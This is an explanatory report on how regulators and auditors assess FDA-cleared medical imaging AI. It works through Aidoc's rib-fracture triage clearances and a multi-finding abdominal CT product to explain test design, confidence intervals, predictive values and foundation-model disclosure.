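# Auditing small task-specific models and adapted foundation models in regulated medical imaging

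## Task-specific models, foundation models and what an audit checks

Radiology departments use machine-learning software to analyse scans, for example to flag a possible bleed on a head scan or mark suspicious spots on a mammogram. In the United States such software is a medical device, and a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. For years companies trained one fairly small model per finding. Since late 2024 the FDA has also cleared products built on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and adapts to many tasks. An audit of either kind of product uses evidence to check whether it does what its maker claims for the patients on whom clinicians will use it, and whether it still does so after an update or a change of scanner.

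The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026. Radiology had 1,230 of them, about 76%, and cardiovascular medicine was second with 154. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that radiology's share of authorisations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

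The list is imprecise. Each row is an authorisation, so an updated version with its own submission number gets a second row, and there are fewer distinct products than rows. The FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions. None of the fields that Lee and Youn drew from the list (date, submission number, device name, company, specialty panel and product code) records how the maker trained the model, so counting the products that contain a foundation model requires further reading.

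### Two routes to a rib fracture detector

A company that wants software to find rib fractures on chest CT, a scan that produces a stack of cross-sectional images, can build a task-specific model. It collects some thousands of chest CTs and pays radiologists to mark every fracture. It then sets up a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless at first. The training program feeds in a scan, compares the network's output with the radiologists' marks, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Engineers call this supervised learning because every scan comes with the right answer. The finished network only scores scans for rib fractures, and the company can in principle list every scan used to train it.

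On the other route, most of the training happens before any work on ribs begins. A developer, possibly a different company, gathers a far larger and more varied collection of images, most of them without labels. Since there are no expert answers to learn from, the developer trains the network on exercises whose answers are already in the data. *Foundation models for radiology* (de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) describes several. In masked autoencoding, the developer blanks out patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. In contrastive learning, the network learns to produce nearly the same numbers for an image and for a rotated or noisy copy of it. A third exercise pairs each scan with its written report and trains the network to generate the report from the scan. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a backbone, which is a network that turns any image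 into a compact numerical summary (an embedding). Similar images have embeddings that lie close together.

Our company now attaches a small output layer for rib fractures to the backbone and trains the combination on its own labelled CTs, a process called fine-tuning. This is commercially appealing because labels are expensive and, as de Almeida and colleagues report, pretrained models typically need fewer of them to reach a given level of performance.

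At this stage, the company can freeze the backbone and train only the new output layer, update a small fraction of the weights, or update all of them. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking among these options; the better choice depended on the task, the data and the comparison. An auditor who reads only that a product was "fine-tuned from a foundation model" therefore does not know how much of the original network remains in it.

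The term "trained from scratch" is used almost as loosely. Strictly, it means starting from random weights, but many small medical models do not start that way. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains that because labelled scans are scarce, developers often start with a network already trained to classify images in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The rib fracture network on the first route may well have been pretrained this way, in which case its pretraining was smaller and less relevant than a foundation model's.

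Definitions of a foundation model differ. De Almeida and colleagues count labelled pretraining on ImageNet as one way to make one. Phuntsho and colleagues require pretraining broad enough to support reuse across many tasks, and do not consider size or the ordinary use of an ImageNet network sufficient. The stricter definition suits an audit better, because a huge store of hospital images might contain the CT scans on which the company later tests its product, while a collection of everyday photographs is unlikely to. Under this definition, a task-specific model is one that a developer trains for a single finding or measurement, starting from either random weights or a generic image network.

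### A narrow model and a narrow claim

People often praise small models for being narrow, which can mean two things. A narrow model has few functions, and its makers know the data used to develop it. A narrow claim means that the company has asked permission to sell the device only for a limited intended use, which is the legal statement of what a device is for, who uses it and on whom.

A model's breadth can differ from the breadth of the claim made for it. In September 2026 DeepHealth received clearance for Chest XRay, which, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), uses a foundation model to detect and localise suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. The model is broad, but the claim is limited to marking locations on one kind of image. Conversely, a company could train a small rib fracture network on adults from three hospitals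 and then seek clearance for patients of every age on any make of scanner.

A narrow claim on a label reduces what the maker has to demonstrate in an audit, but not the range of things that influenced the model's weights. The claim also can't establish whether a narrow model fails in fewer ways, for instance by relying less on shortcuts such as scanner markings that happen to correlate with the disease.

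### Routes to market and types of device

Most imaging AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Mesko counts 1,553 of the 1,614 listed devices under this route and notes that it generally requires no new clinical trial. When no predicate exists and the risk is low to moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, which accounts for 40 devices. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness and accounts for 21 devices.

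Intended use also determines the software's device type, which in turn determines the test. A manufacturer could sell the same rib fracture network under several descriptions.

Triage software alerts clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), it may not point to a location in the image or remove any scan from the reading queue, and ordinary care continues in parallel. According to the FDA's product-code page for this type of device, the software gives no information from its image analysis beyond the alert. The maker must show that the triage is effective, for example that clinicians reach flagged scans sooner. The maker must also supply a standalone test, which compares the software's output with expert labels without a clinician using the software.

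As a detection device, the software would mark the suspicious rib. The maker then has to show that clinicians read scans better with the marks, usually through a reader study in which clinicians interpret scans with and without the software.

Diagnosis devices characterise a finding that has already been detected. The eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* limits the type to possible cancers, so a fracture product would not fit. A combined type covers software that both finds and characterises, and its eCFR definition includes fractures. For this type, the maker must give the FDA results from a standalone test and evidence that the software improves reading by people whose training and experience match those of the intended users.

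In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition from Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, to exempt certain devices of these types from 510(k) review under set conditions. According to Carey, the agency said that the methods for evaluating a detection task differ from those for evaluating a diagnostic score on a finding the user has selected. It also argued that one clearance does not show that a company will develop its next device competently.

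### Reading a test result

Suppose the company tests its fracture software on 1,000 scans that it kept out of training. Expert readers have agreed which 100 of them show a fracture. These numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fracture | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%.

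Both figures depend on a threshold that the company chooses. The network gives each scan a score, and the software flags scans that score above the threshold. With a lower threshold, the software catches more fractures but also flags more scans without one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of fracture-free scans flagged, at every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) condenses it into one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC summarizes all thresholds and a hospital uses the product at only one, a test report also needs the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

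A different sample of 1,000 scans would give slightly different results. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Wilson's method, a standard one, gives an interval of about 83% to 94% for the sensitivity above and 93% to 96% for the specificity, which is based on nine times as many scans. If only ten of the fracture scans came from patients over 80 and the software flagged nine of them, the sensitivity in that group would again be 90%, but the interval would run from 60% to 98%, too wide to be of much use to a geriatric ward. For this reason, the eCFR requires makers of triage, detection and combined devices to test enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with particular conditions or images from particular equipment, to estimate the performance and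 its confidence interval in each.

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really have the finding. In the table it is 90 of 135, or 67%. It depends on how common the finding is, through the formula

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

In the test set, one scan in ten showed a fracture. In a clinic where one in fifty does, the same software with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 27%, so nearly three in four of the scans it flagged would be false alarms.

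The share of a triage product's flags that are correct depends on how common the condition is among the cases. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules on radiological devices, gives test results for BriefCase, which triages chest X-rays for pneumothorax (air around the lung). The test set had 619 cases, 139 of them positive. Sensitivity was 94.2% (interval 89.9% to 97.8%), specificity was 90.8% (88.1% to 93.1%) and the AUC was 0.969. On that mix of cases, about three flags in four would be correct. If only 2% of a hospital's chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, the same rates would make about one flag in six correct.

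### Who checks what

The maker designs and runs the tests that support a clearance, and has the most direct access to the weights and the labelled data. The FDA reviews the maker's description of the algorithm, the test protocols fixed in advance, the results and the hazard analysis. This review does find gaps. According to Carey's account of the FDA's answer to Harrison.ai, the agency looked at all the devices it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put every submission on hold at some point, in each case partly over the testing methods or results. Many of these submissions came from companies with an earlier authorisation. The agency was defending its own role, and the figure doesn't show how serious the gaps were, but it is evidence against accepting a company's track record in place of a test.

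A hospital, by contrast, usually sees only the product's outputs and needs to know whether they are accurate for its own scanners and patients. De Almeida and colleagues cite evidence that performance can change with the patient's position, the make of scanner and the prevalence of disease, and that it can decline over time. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong, because they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed, giving the example of screening mammograms, on which a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

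Outside researchers can study questions that clearance leaves open, especially whether a device improves patient outcomes, but few have done so. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the literature for every AI device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Such a search misses studies that companies neither registered nor published, though these probably wouldn't change the result much. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) made a similar point about the Harrison.ai petition, saying that most imaging models rely on retrospective data alone.

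Testing gaps also appear earlier, in research on adapted foundation models. Of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 173 had confirmed external validation, meaning a test on data from institutions that supplied none of the training data. Ten reported whether the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right, or another measure of its uncertainty.

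## How the FDA tested one product before and after it was rebuilt on a foundation model

Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells hospitals triage programs called BriefCase, one of which checks CT scans for broken ribs. Aidoc has obtained 510(k) clearance for three versions of this program, each with a newly trained algorithm, and the company says the third runs on a foundation model. The task hardly changed between versions, so their test results can reasonably be compared.

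The FDA identifies each version by a submission number: K202992 (cleared in April 2021), K230020 (February 2023) and K243548 (December 2024). Aidoc ran the tests, and the FDA reviewed the results. Aidoc also wrote a public summary for each version. The FDA publishes the 2024 summary with its clearance letter, and Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, hosts the text of the two earlier ones.

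All three versions work the same way. The hospital's system sends each CT to a server, where the software scores it. If the score is above the threshold, a notification pops up on a clinician's screen with a small, low-quality, unmarked preview image. The software looks for three or more acute rib fractures, so a patient with only one or two counts as a negative case.

### Choosing the scans

Each test was retrospective, meaning that Aidoc used scans hospitals had already taken. For the 2021 version, it used 279 scans from three sites, two of them in the United States. For each later version, it reported using 308 scans from five US sites.

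The entry rules were nearly identical each time. Patients had to be adults, the scanner needed at least 64 detectors, and the slices had to be 0.5 to 5 mm thick. Aidoc left out technically inadequate scans, including those with motion artefacts, severe metal artefacts or too small a field of view. Injured patients often move, and some have metal implants, so the published accuracy figures do not cover some of the scans an emergency department will produce.

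About a third of the scans were positive (91 of 279 in the first test and 104 of 308 in the later ones), far more than most hospitals would see. The reason is practical, because if one scan in ten were positive, Aidoc would have needed more than a thousand scans to find 104 positives, and fewer positives would have widened the confidence interval for sensitivity. Adding positives doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity, since sensitivity is calculated only from positive scans and specificity only from negative ones, but the positives need to resemble those hospitals normally see. According to Innolitics' *BriefCase, RIB Fractures Triage (RibFx)*, which reproduces the 2021 summary, Aidoc acquired those scans consecutively from emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, which guards against picking easy cases. Aidoc did not repeat the statement in the later summaries.

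The test scans also have to be separate from the training scans. In 2021 Aidoc reported that no patient's data appeared in both sets. In 2023 and 2024 it wrote that the test cases were "distinct in time or center" from the training cases. Under that wording, the same hospital could have supplied training scans from one year and test scans from another, which would be a weaker check than external validation. In 2024 Aidoc added that it had kept the test data away from the people developing the algorithm and that its quality procedures governed use of the data.

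### Establishing the right answer

Each scan's reference label recorded whether it showed three or more acute fractures. In the 2021 test, two radiologists labelled each scan, and a third settled any disagreement. For the later tests, Aidoc used three senior board-certified radiologists, who decided by majority vote in 2023.

Aidoc and the FDA call the result the ground truth, although it is an expert opinion based on the same images that the software analyses. If most radiologists would overlook a faint fracture, the software is marked as raising a false alarm for finding it and is not penalised for missing it. The cut-off at three also adds doubt, since a scan with two obvious fractures and a questionable third could be labelled either way. Aidoc did not report how often its radiologists disagreed, so it is hard to judge how many labels were borderline.

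### Passing the test

Before running the software on the test scans, Aidoc set performance goals of an AUC above 0.95 and sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Setting goals in advance prevents a company from choosing targets to fit its results. The software would pass only if the lower end of each 95% confidence interval exceeded the goal, which is stricter than requiring only the measured value to exceed it.

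In 2024 the AUC was 97.2%, with an interval of 95.5% to 99.0%, so the lower end exceeded the goal by half a percentage point. Sensitivity was 95.2% (89.1% to 98.4%) and specificity was 95.1% (91.2% to 97.6%), both far above what Aidoc needed. The lower end of each interval only had to be above 80%. Using exact binomial intervals, the software could have missed 12 of the 104 positive scans and raised false alarms on 29 of the 204 negative scans and still met both goals. Aidoc's 2024 summary lists four additional thresholds that met the goals, including one with a sensitivity of 88.5%, at which the software misses about one positive scan in nine. The AUC goal was harder to meet, but AUC measures performance across all thresholds, and a hospital uses the software at only one.

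Triage software must also save time. In the 2021 test, Aidoc analyzed 67 correctly flagged scans from the two US sites. Radiologists had first opened these scans an average of 89.4 minutes after acquisition, while the software's notification took 4.2 minutes. The alerts would save about 85 minutes on average if radiologists responded immediately. For later versions, Aidoc only compared the notification time with that of the previous version. This time fell from 252 seconds to 70 in 2023 and to 41 in 2024. The public evidence that radiologists open scans sooner because of the alerts still consists of those 67 cases and the assumption that radiologists respond immediately.

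### The three versions side by side

The summaries give percentages, but error counts are easier to compare. The 2024 table of patients' sex lists 97 positive and 201 negative cases, and a footnote adds seven positives and three negatives whose sex was unknown, for a total of 104 positives and 204 negatives. A sensitivity of 95.2% means that the software missed five of the 104 positives, and a specificity of 95.1% means that it wrongly flagged ten of the 204 negatives. Error counts for the other two versions can be calculated the same way.

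| | K202992 (2021) | K230020 (2023) | K243548 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main change to the algorithm, as described in the summary | First rib fracture version | Larger training set | "Changes in algorithm training process" |
| Test scans | 279 | 308 | 308 |
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.976 (0.960–0.991) | 0.980 (0.966–0.994) | 0.972 (0.955–0.990) |
| Sensitivity | 96.7% | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| Missed cases | 3 of 91 | 2 of 104 | 5 of 104 |
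| Specificity | 90.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| False alarms | 18 of 188 | 14 of 204 | 10 of 204 |
| Stated positive predictive value | 52.9% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| Mean time to notification | 252 s | 70 s | 41 s |
| Days from submission to clearance | 196 | 29 | 26 |

The FDA took 196 days to clear the first version, according to the Innolitics record. Its predicate was a BriefCase program for a different condition, blood clots in the lung. The FDA received the submission for the 2024 version on 15 November 2024 and cleared it on 11 December, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. This review was faster because Aidoc used a Special 510(k), a shorter route for a company that modifies its own cleared device.

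### One set of 308 scans, used twice

The 2023 and 2024 tests almost certainly used the same scans. In 2024 Aidoc referred, in an awkwardly worded sentence, to the test set "used for the most recent clearance (K230020)". The two summaries also match in every detail they both give. The patients' mean age is 65.1 years, the standard deviation is 15.5 and the range is 20 to 90. The positives include 36 women and 61 men, and the sex of ten patients is unknown. GE made the scanner in 150 cases, Philips in 64, Siemens in 53 and Toshiba in 41. A fresh sample would not reproduce all these numbers. Aidoc might have copied the old tables by mistake, but the percentages reported in 2024 also fit 104 positives and 204 negatives exactly.

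Because both versions were tested on the same scans, they can be compared directly. The version that Aidoc says it built on a foundation model missed three more fracture cases than the old one and raised four fewer false alarms. Neither difference is strong evidence that one version is better. Only the scans on which the versions disagree help to tell them apart. Suppose they disagreed on just three of the scans with fractures, and the old version was right each time. If the versions were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same version one time in four. If the difference in false alarms likewise came from just four disagreements, the figure would be one in eight. Any disagreements in the other direction would weaken the evidence further.

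At the additional thresholds set to catch 102 of the 104 positives, the 2023 version raised 14 false alarms and the 2024 version raised 20. At those set to raise only ten false alarms, the 2023 version caught 92 positives and the 2024 version caught 99. The newer version therefore looks better for a hospital that wants few false alarms, and slightly worse for one that wants to miss as few positives as possible. The gap of seven positives is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest of several possible comparisons, and Aidoc did not publish the case-by-case results needed for a proper test.

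The best-known problem with reusing a test set is that a company can, even without meaning to, select software that happens to suit it. Suppose a company has twenty candidate versions with unrelated errors, each of which would catch 95% of fracture cases in the long run. On 104 positive scans, each version would miss about five on average, but the best of the twenty would typically miss only one or two by chance. If the company ran all twenty on the test set and submitted the best one, it would report a sensitivity of 98% or 99% for software whose real sensitivity is 95%. The confidence interval would not account for this selection, because the formula assumes that the company tested one version once. A milder form of the problem occurs when a team adjusts each release after seeing how the last one scored.

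There is no sign that Aidoc did any of this, and sequestering the data is the standard precaution against it. Tuning to the test set should also raise the scores, but between 2023 and 2024 the AUC fell slightly and the misses rose. Reuse therefore probably inflated the scores only a little here. To confirm that, an auditor would ask for a log of each time Aidoc ran a candidate version on these scans and what the developers learned from it.

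A less obvious drawback is that the second test added no new patients. Aidoc submitted the 2023 version in January of that year, so the scans behind the December 2024 clearance were all at least 22 months old. If the five hospitals were unusual in some way, that could affect both results. Good results from two tests on the same scans are much weaker evidence about other hospitals than good results on two separate sets of scans.

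The claim also widened, from chest CTs in the 2023 version to any CT that includes the ribs in the 2024 version. That can include abdominal scans, which usually show the lower ribs. If the 308 scans are the same, Aidoc tested the wider claim on scans chosen under the 2023 entry rule, which admitted only chest CTs. Some may have been combined examinations of the chest and abdomen, and Aidoc may have given the FDA further evidence that it did not publish. This mismatch between the claim and the test scans could have arisen just as easily with a small network.

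Aidoc also did not publish separate accuracy figures for any patient group or scanner make, although the rules for this type of device require enough cases to estimate them. The test set has only 36 positive scans known to be from women. Even if the software had detected all 36, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity among women would be about 90%.

### Where the 68.3% comes from

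In the 2024 test, 99 of the 109 flagged scans (91%) were true positives, but Aidoc reported a positive predictive value of 68.3%. The summary doesn't label this number, but it comes directly after the negative predictive value and no other measure fits. Aidoc must have assumed that fractures are less common than they were in the test set.

The assumed prevalence is easy to recover with odds. The odds that a flagged scan is a true positive equal the odds before the software looked at it, multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio:

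PPV / (1 − PPV) = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)].

The likelihood ratio is 0.952 / 0.049, or about 19.4. A predictive value of 68.3% corresponds to odds of 0.683 / 0.317, or 2.15. Dividing 2.15 by 19.4 gives 0.111, or odds of one to nine, which correspond to a prevalence of 10%. The predictive values in the 2021 and 2023 summaries also imply a prevalence of 10%.

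Aidoc did not explain this choice. In a trauma centre, one chest CT in ten might realistically show three or more fresh rib fractures. The proportion would be much lower in a hospital that mostly uses CT to follow cancer patients. If it were 2%, a thousand scans would include 20 positives and 980 negatives. The software would catch 19 of the positives and wrongly flag 48 of the negatives, so only 19 of its 67 alerts, about 28%, would be correct.

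The same reasoning applies to Aidoc's device for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Aidoc reported a positive predictive value of 24.7%, a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 92.8% in the device's summary (K251406), which the FDA published in 2025. Those figures imply a prevalence of about 2.5%. A hospital comparing the two products by predictive value would conclude that the rib fracture software was far more trustworthy, but most of the difference comes from the assumed prevalence.

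### How the foundation model entered the record

In the 2024 summary, Aidoc wrote that the new rib fracture version and its predicate were identical in most respects and used the same design of deep learning algorithm. It said they differed mostly in performance and in "changes in algorithm training process". Its description of the training mentions only labelled images of the condition, and the term "foundation model" does not appear.

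When Aidoc announced the clearance, it described a new version built on its CARE1 foundation model, and its chief product officer called the change "a paradigm shift". This announcement is the main evidence that K243548 contains a foundation model, and no FDA document for the rib fracture product confirms it.

Aidoc submitted its aortic dissection device, K251406, in May 2025. The submission used the same phrase about changes in the training process and named K243548 as a reference device, meaning a cleared device that a company cites for support in addition to the predicate. The FDA cleared K251406 in 24 days, and Aidoc then used it as the predicate for K252970, a program that flags eleven findings on body CT. The summary for K251406 does not say that the device was built on a foundation model. Aidoc confirmed this in the summary for K252970, dated January 2026 and published by the FDA,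 which describes K251406 as a locked algorithm "fine tuned from a foundation model".

A company using the 510(k) route has some reason to write this way, because it has to show that its device resembles the predicate. In 2024 and 2025 the predicates were Aidoc's own older versions, and general wording made the new devices look similar to them. By 2026 the new device openly relied on a foundation model, and the resemblance was easier to show if the predicate did too. This is an inference from the order of events. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) similarly argues that companies across the industry use familiar terms to make the comparison easier and to reveal less to competitors. Innolitics sells help with such submissions, so it knows the practice well but has an interest in presenting it as skilful.

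The public wording does not show what the FDA knew, and the agency's reviewers may well have known about CARE1 in 2024. The regulation for triage software requires a detailed description of the algorithm, including each major component, and the reviewers receive that description. The FDA warns on the page for its list of AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that public summaries leave out most of the information a submission may contain.

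The 2024 summary also contains mistakes. In the conclusion, Aidoc wrote that the rib fracture software is meant to flag incidental pulmonary embolism, a sentence that also appears in the conclusion for the aortic dissection device. It gave the likelihood ratio as 19.149, but the counts give 19.419. It reported notification times for 104 correctly flagged scans, although the software correctly flagged only 99. Two of the four additional thresholds have the same specificity as the default, 95.1%, but progressively lower sensitivity, so as printed they have no advantage over it. One of them repeats a pair of figures from the 2023 summary and may be left over from it. None of these mistakes changes the main result, but outsiders have little besides the summary to rely on.

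### How many summaries name a foundation model

Innolitics searched for the term "foundation model" in May 2026 and found it in two summaries, both from Aidoc: K252970 and K253578, which was cleared in February 2026 for four findings that include pneumothorax and shoulder fractures. The FDA's text for K252970 and Innolitics's copy of the K253578 summary both refer to a "foundation model-based" AI system, which supports both findings. Innolitics also lists twelve other devices that it links to foundation models or related designs. Eight of those links are inferences, mostly from publicity and research papers, and some are weak. The list includes Paige Prostate, a pathology product that, according to the article, runs on an older kind of model.

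The count of two may be out of date because it predates the clearance of DeepHealth's Chest XRay. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the product as reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray platforms derived from a foundation model.

On a 2025 copy of the web page for its list of AI-enabled devices, the FDA said it would explore ways to identify and tag devices that incorporate foundation models. It encouraged companies to put the relevant information in their summaries but did not require it. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide updated in October 2026, still described tagging as something the agency had signalled it would do, so the tags had probably not appeared by then. In a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) also raised questions about foundation models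 and invited comments until 19 October.

Other FDA summaries also often lack information about the model. For *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), Salih, Díaz and colleagues retrieved 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025, excluded 586 for lack of relevant evidence, and assessed the remaining 519 against six principles for trustworthy medical AI. The most relevant principle here is traceability, which covers the origin of the data and the model, quality control and logging. Only 43 summaries contained evidence of it, which is 8.3% of those assessed and about 4% of those retrieved. About a quarter of the assessed summaries contained no evidence for any of the six principles, and none covered all six. Later summaries were no more complete overall than earlier ones, and radiology did no better than other specialties. Salih and colleagues note that they measured reporting, and that companies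 may have done work they did not describe. Aidoc's summaries are fairly informative by comparison, since they at least give the patients' ages and sex and the makes of scanner.

Other public documents do not necessarily help. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, keeps a registry in which companies describe their products in a standard format. Its entry for this product, *BriefCase-Triage for Rib Fracture*, covers the February 2023 version, so a hospital that relied on it would learn nothing about the December 2024 version or the foundation model behind it.

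### Whether the type of model matters to the test

A standalone test scores only the software's outputs, so there is a good argument that none of this should affect it. The 2024 version missed five cases, and a small network that missed the same five should get the same score. The FDA held all three versions to the same goals, and the rebuilt one met them with results close to its predecessor's. Justifying a harder test for products with a foundation model would require evidence that they fail in ways this kind of test doesn't detect, and the rib fracture results contain no such evidence.

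A test score indicates how a model will perform on future patients only if the test scans had no part in making the model, and checking that requires knowing how the company made it. For the 2021 version, Aidoc could compare the list of patients in the training set with the list in the test set. For the 2024 version, the comparison also has to include the data that went into CARE1, a problem discussed in a later section. Aidoc did not mention that earlier stage of training in the 2024 summary, so someone who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about those data. Nor could that reader tell that the rib fracture and aortic dissection products may share a backbone, and that a fault in one might therefore be worth looking for in the other.

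The narrower model was no easier to test in this case. Both versions were tested on the same scans against the same goals, and the small number of positives limited what could be concluded from either result. The older version is easier to document because it has less training data to account for. Aidoc could reduce that advantage by naming the pretrained model, its version, and the sources of its training data in the public summary. Disclosing the use of a foundation model evidently does not prevent clearance, since Aidoc did so in the K252970 summary and the FDA cleared the device in 112 days.

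## Testing one model that reports many findings or drafts a report

The rib fracture program gives one yes-or-no answer per scan, so a single table of hits, misses and false alarms covers all its output. K252970, one of the two Aidoc products whose public summaries mention a foundation model, gives eleven such answers. The FDA cleared it in January 2026 for CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis in adults. It checks for diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), abscesses, appendicitis, bowel with a poor blood supply or gas in its wall, obstructing kidney stones, blockages of the small and large bowel, injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney, and pelvic fractures. The clinician gets a flag and a preview image for each suspected finding.

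### Eleven tests on overlapping sets of scans

Aidoc in effect ran the single-finding test eleven times. According to the summary published by the FDA (2026), each finding had its own set of 280 scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists supplied the reference labels. About half the scans in each set showed that set's finding. The eleven sets drew on 1,769 different scans, so each scan appeared in an average of about 1.7 sets.

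The goals were the same as for the rib fracture program, and the software met them for all eleven findings. The narrowest margin was for small bowel obstruction, where the lower end of the AUC interval was 95.2% and the goal was 95%. Aidoc published percentages, and the error counts can be calculated from them.

| Finding | Positives | Missed | Negatives | Falsely flagged | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
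| Diverticulitis | 146 | 2 | 134 | 2 | 1.5% |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 139 | 7 | 141 | 6 | 4.3% |
| Appendicitis | 141 | 3 | 139 | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poor bowel blood supply or gas in the wall | 146 | 5 | 134 | 5 | 3.7% |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 150 | 9 | 130 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 154 | 7 | 126 | 5 | 4.0% |
| Large bowel obstruction | 145 | 3 | 135 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Spleen injury | 140 | 1 | 140 | 2 | 1.4% |
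| Liver injury | 140 | 2 | 140 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Kidney injury | 140 | 2 | 140 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Pelvic fracture | 143 | 5 | 137 | 5 | 3.6% |
| All eleven | 1,584 | 46 | 1,496 | 36 | |

The results are good for each individual finding. Reusing scans makes sense because radiologists' time is expensive, but the results are weaker evidence than separate studies would provide, as with the reused rib fracture scans.

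The claim is also broader than the published detail. It covers scans with and without contrast, an injected dye that makes blood vessels and organs easier to see. Doctors normally want contrast when they suspect a spleen injury or poor blood supply to the bowel, because both are hard to see without it. Aidoc published the scanner makes, slice thicknesses, ages and sexes for each finding, but not how many scans used contrast or how accuracy differed with and without it. For kidney injury, only 36 of the positive scans came from women.

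Aidoc wrote that it also assessed positive predictive values, but it did not report them. Suppose, for illustration, that each finding appears in 1% of scans. In 1,000 scans, the software would raise about 107 correct flags and 264 false ones, so 29% of its flags would be correct.

Aidoc reported an average time to notification of 45 seconds, compared it with 10.7 seconds for its earlier aortic dissection program, and described the two as comparable. The new time is about four times as long, but either delay is trivial compared with a reading queue of an hour or more.

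### The chance of a false flag on a clean scan

A radiologist who opens a scan because of a false flag has lost the same few minutes whichever of the eleven findings set it off. What matters for workload is therefore how many scans with none of the eleven findings get at least one false flag. If the software's errors on different findings are independent, the answer follows from the specificities. The chance that a clean scan passes all eleven checks is the product of the eleven specificities, so

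P(at least one false flag) = 1 − (sp₁ × sp₂ × … × sp₁₁) = 1 − 0.763 = 0.237.

About 24% of clean scans would get a false flag, although no single finding has a false-flag rate above 4.3%.

The 24% figure assumes that false flags for different findings are independent. If they overlap as much as possible, so that every scan with any false flag also has one for an abscess, the finding with the highest false-flag rate, only 4.3% of clean scans are affected. If no two false flags ever fall on the same scan, the rates add up to 26.6%. The true figure is probably below 24%, because the things that confuse image software, such as metal implants or patient movement, tend to disturb several findings together.

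The average number of false flags is 266 per 1,000 clean scans, regardless of this overlap. If the errors cluster, fewer scans are affected, but each has more false flags.

Each specificity comes from only 126 to 141 negative scans, so sampling error alone gives the 24% figure a range of roughly 17% to 30%, if the eleven sets are treated as separate samples. Some of the negative scans also showed other conditions. Aidoc lists inflammatory disease, cancer and trauma among them, and a scan in the negative group for appendicitis may well have shown diverticulitis. Software is more likely to produce a false positive on such scans than on a normal abdomen, so the false-positive rate on clean scans could be lower than these specificities imply.

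Aidoc could settle the matter by publishing a scan-level rate, but the summary doesn't include one, and the study's design makes it hard to calculate. Counting false flags on clean scans requires knowing which scans are free of all eleven findings. Experts only had to label each set of scans for that set's own finding, and the average scan belonged to fewer than two sets. A company could fix this by having radiologists check a few hundred consecutive abdominal scans from ordinary practice for all eleven findings.

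The figure depends heavily on the thresholds. For each finding Aidoc offers four settings besides the default, and all of them met the goals.

| Setting | Positives missed, of 1,584 | Clean scans with a false flag, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 25 | 56% |
| Default | 46 | 24% |
| Most specific | 126 | 4% |

A hospital that chose the most sensitive setting for every finding would detect only 21 more of the 1,584 positives than at the default, and more than half of its clean scans would have at least one false flag. Each setting looks reasonable when a buyer considers one finding at a time.

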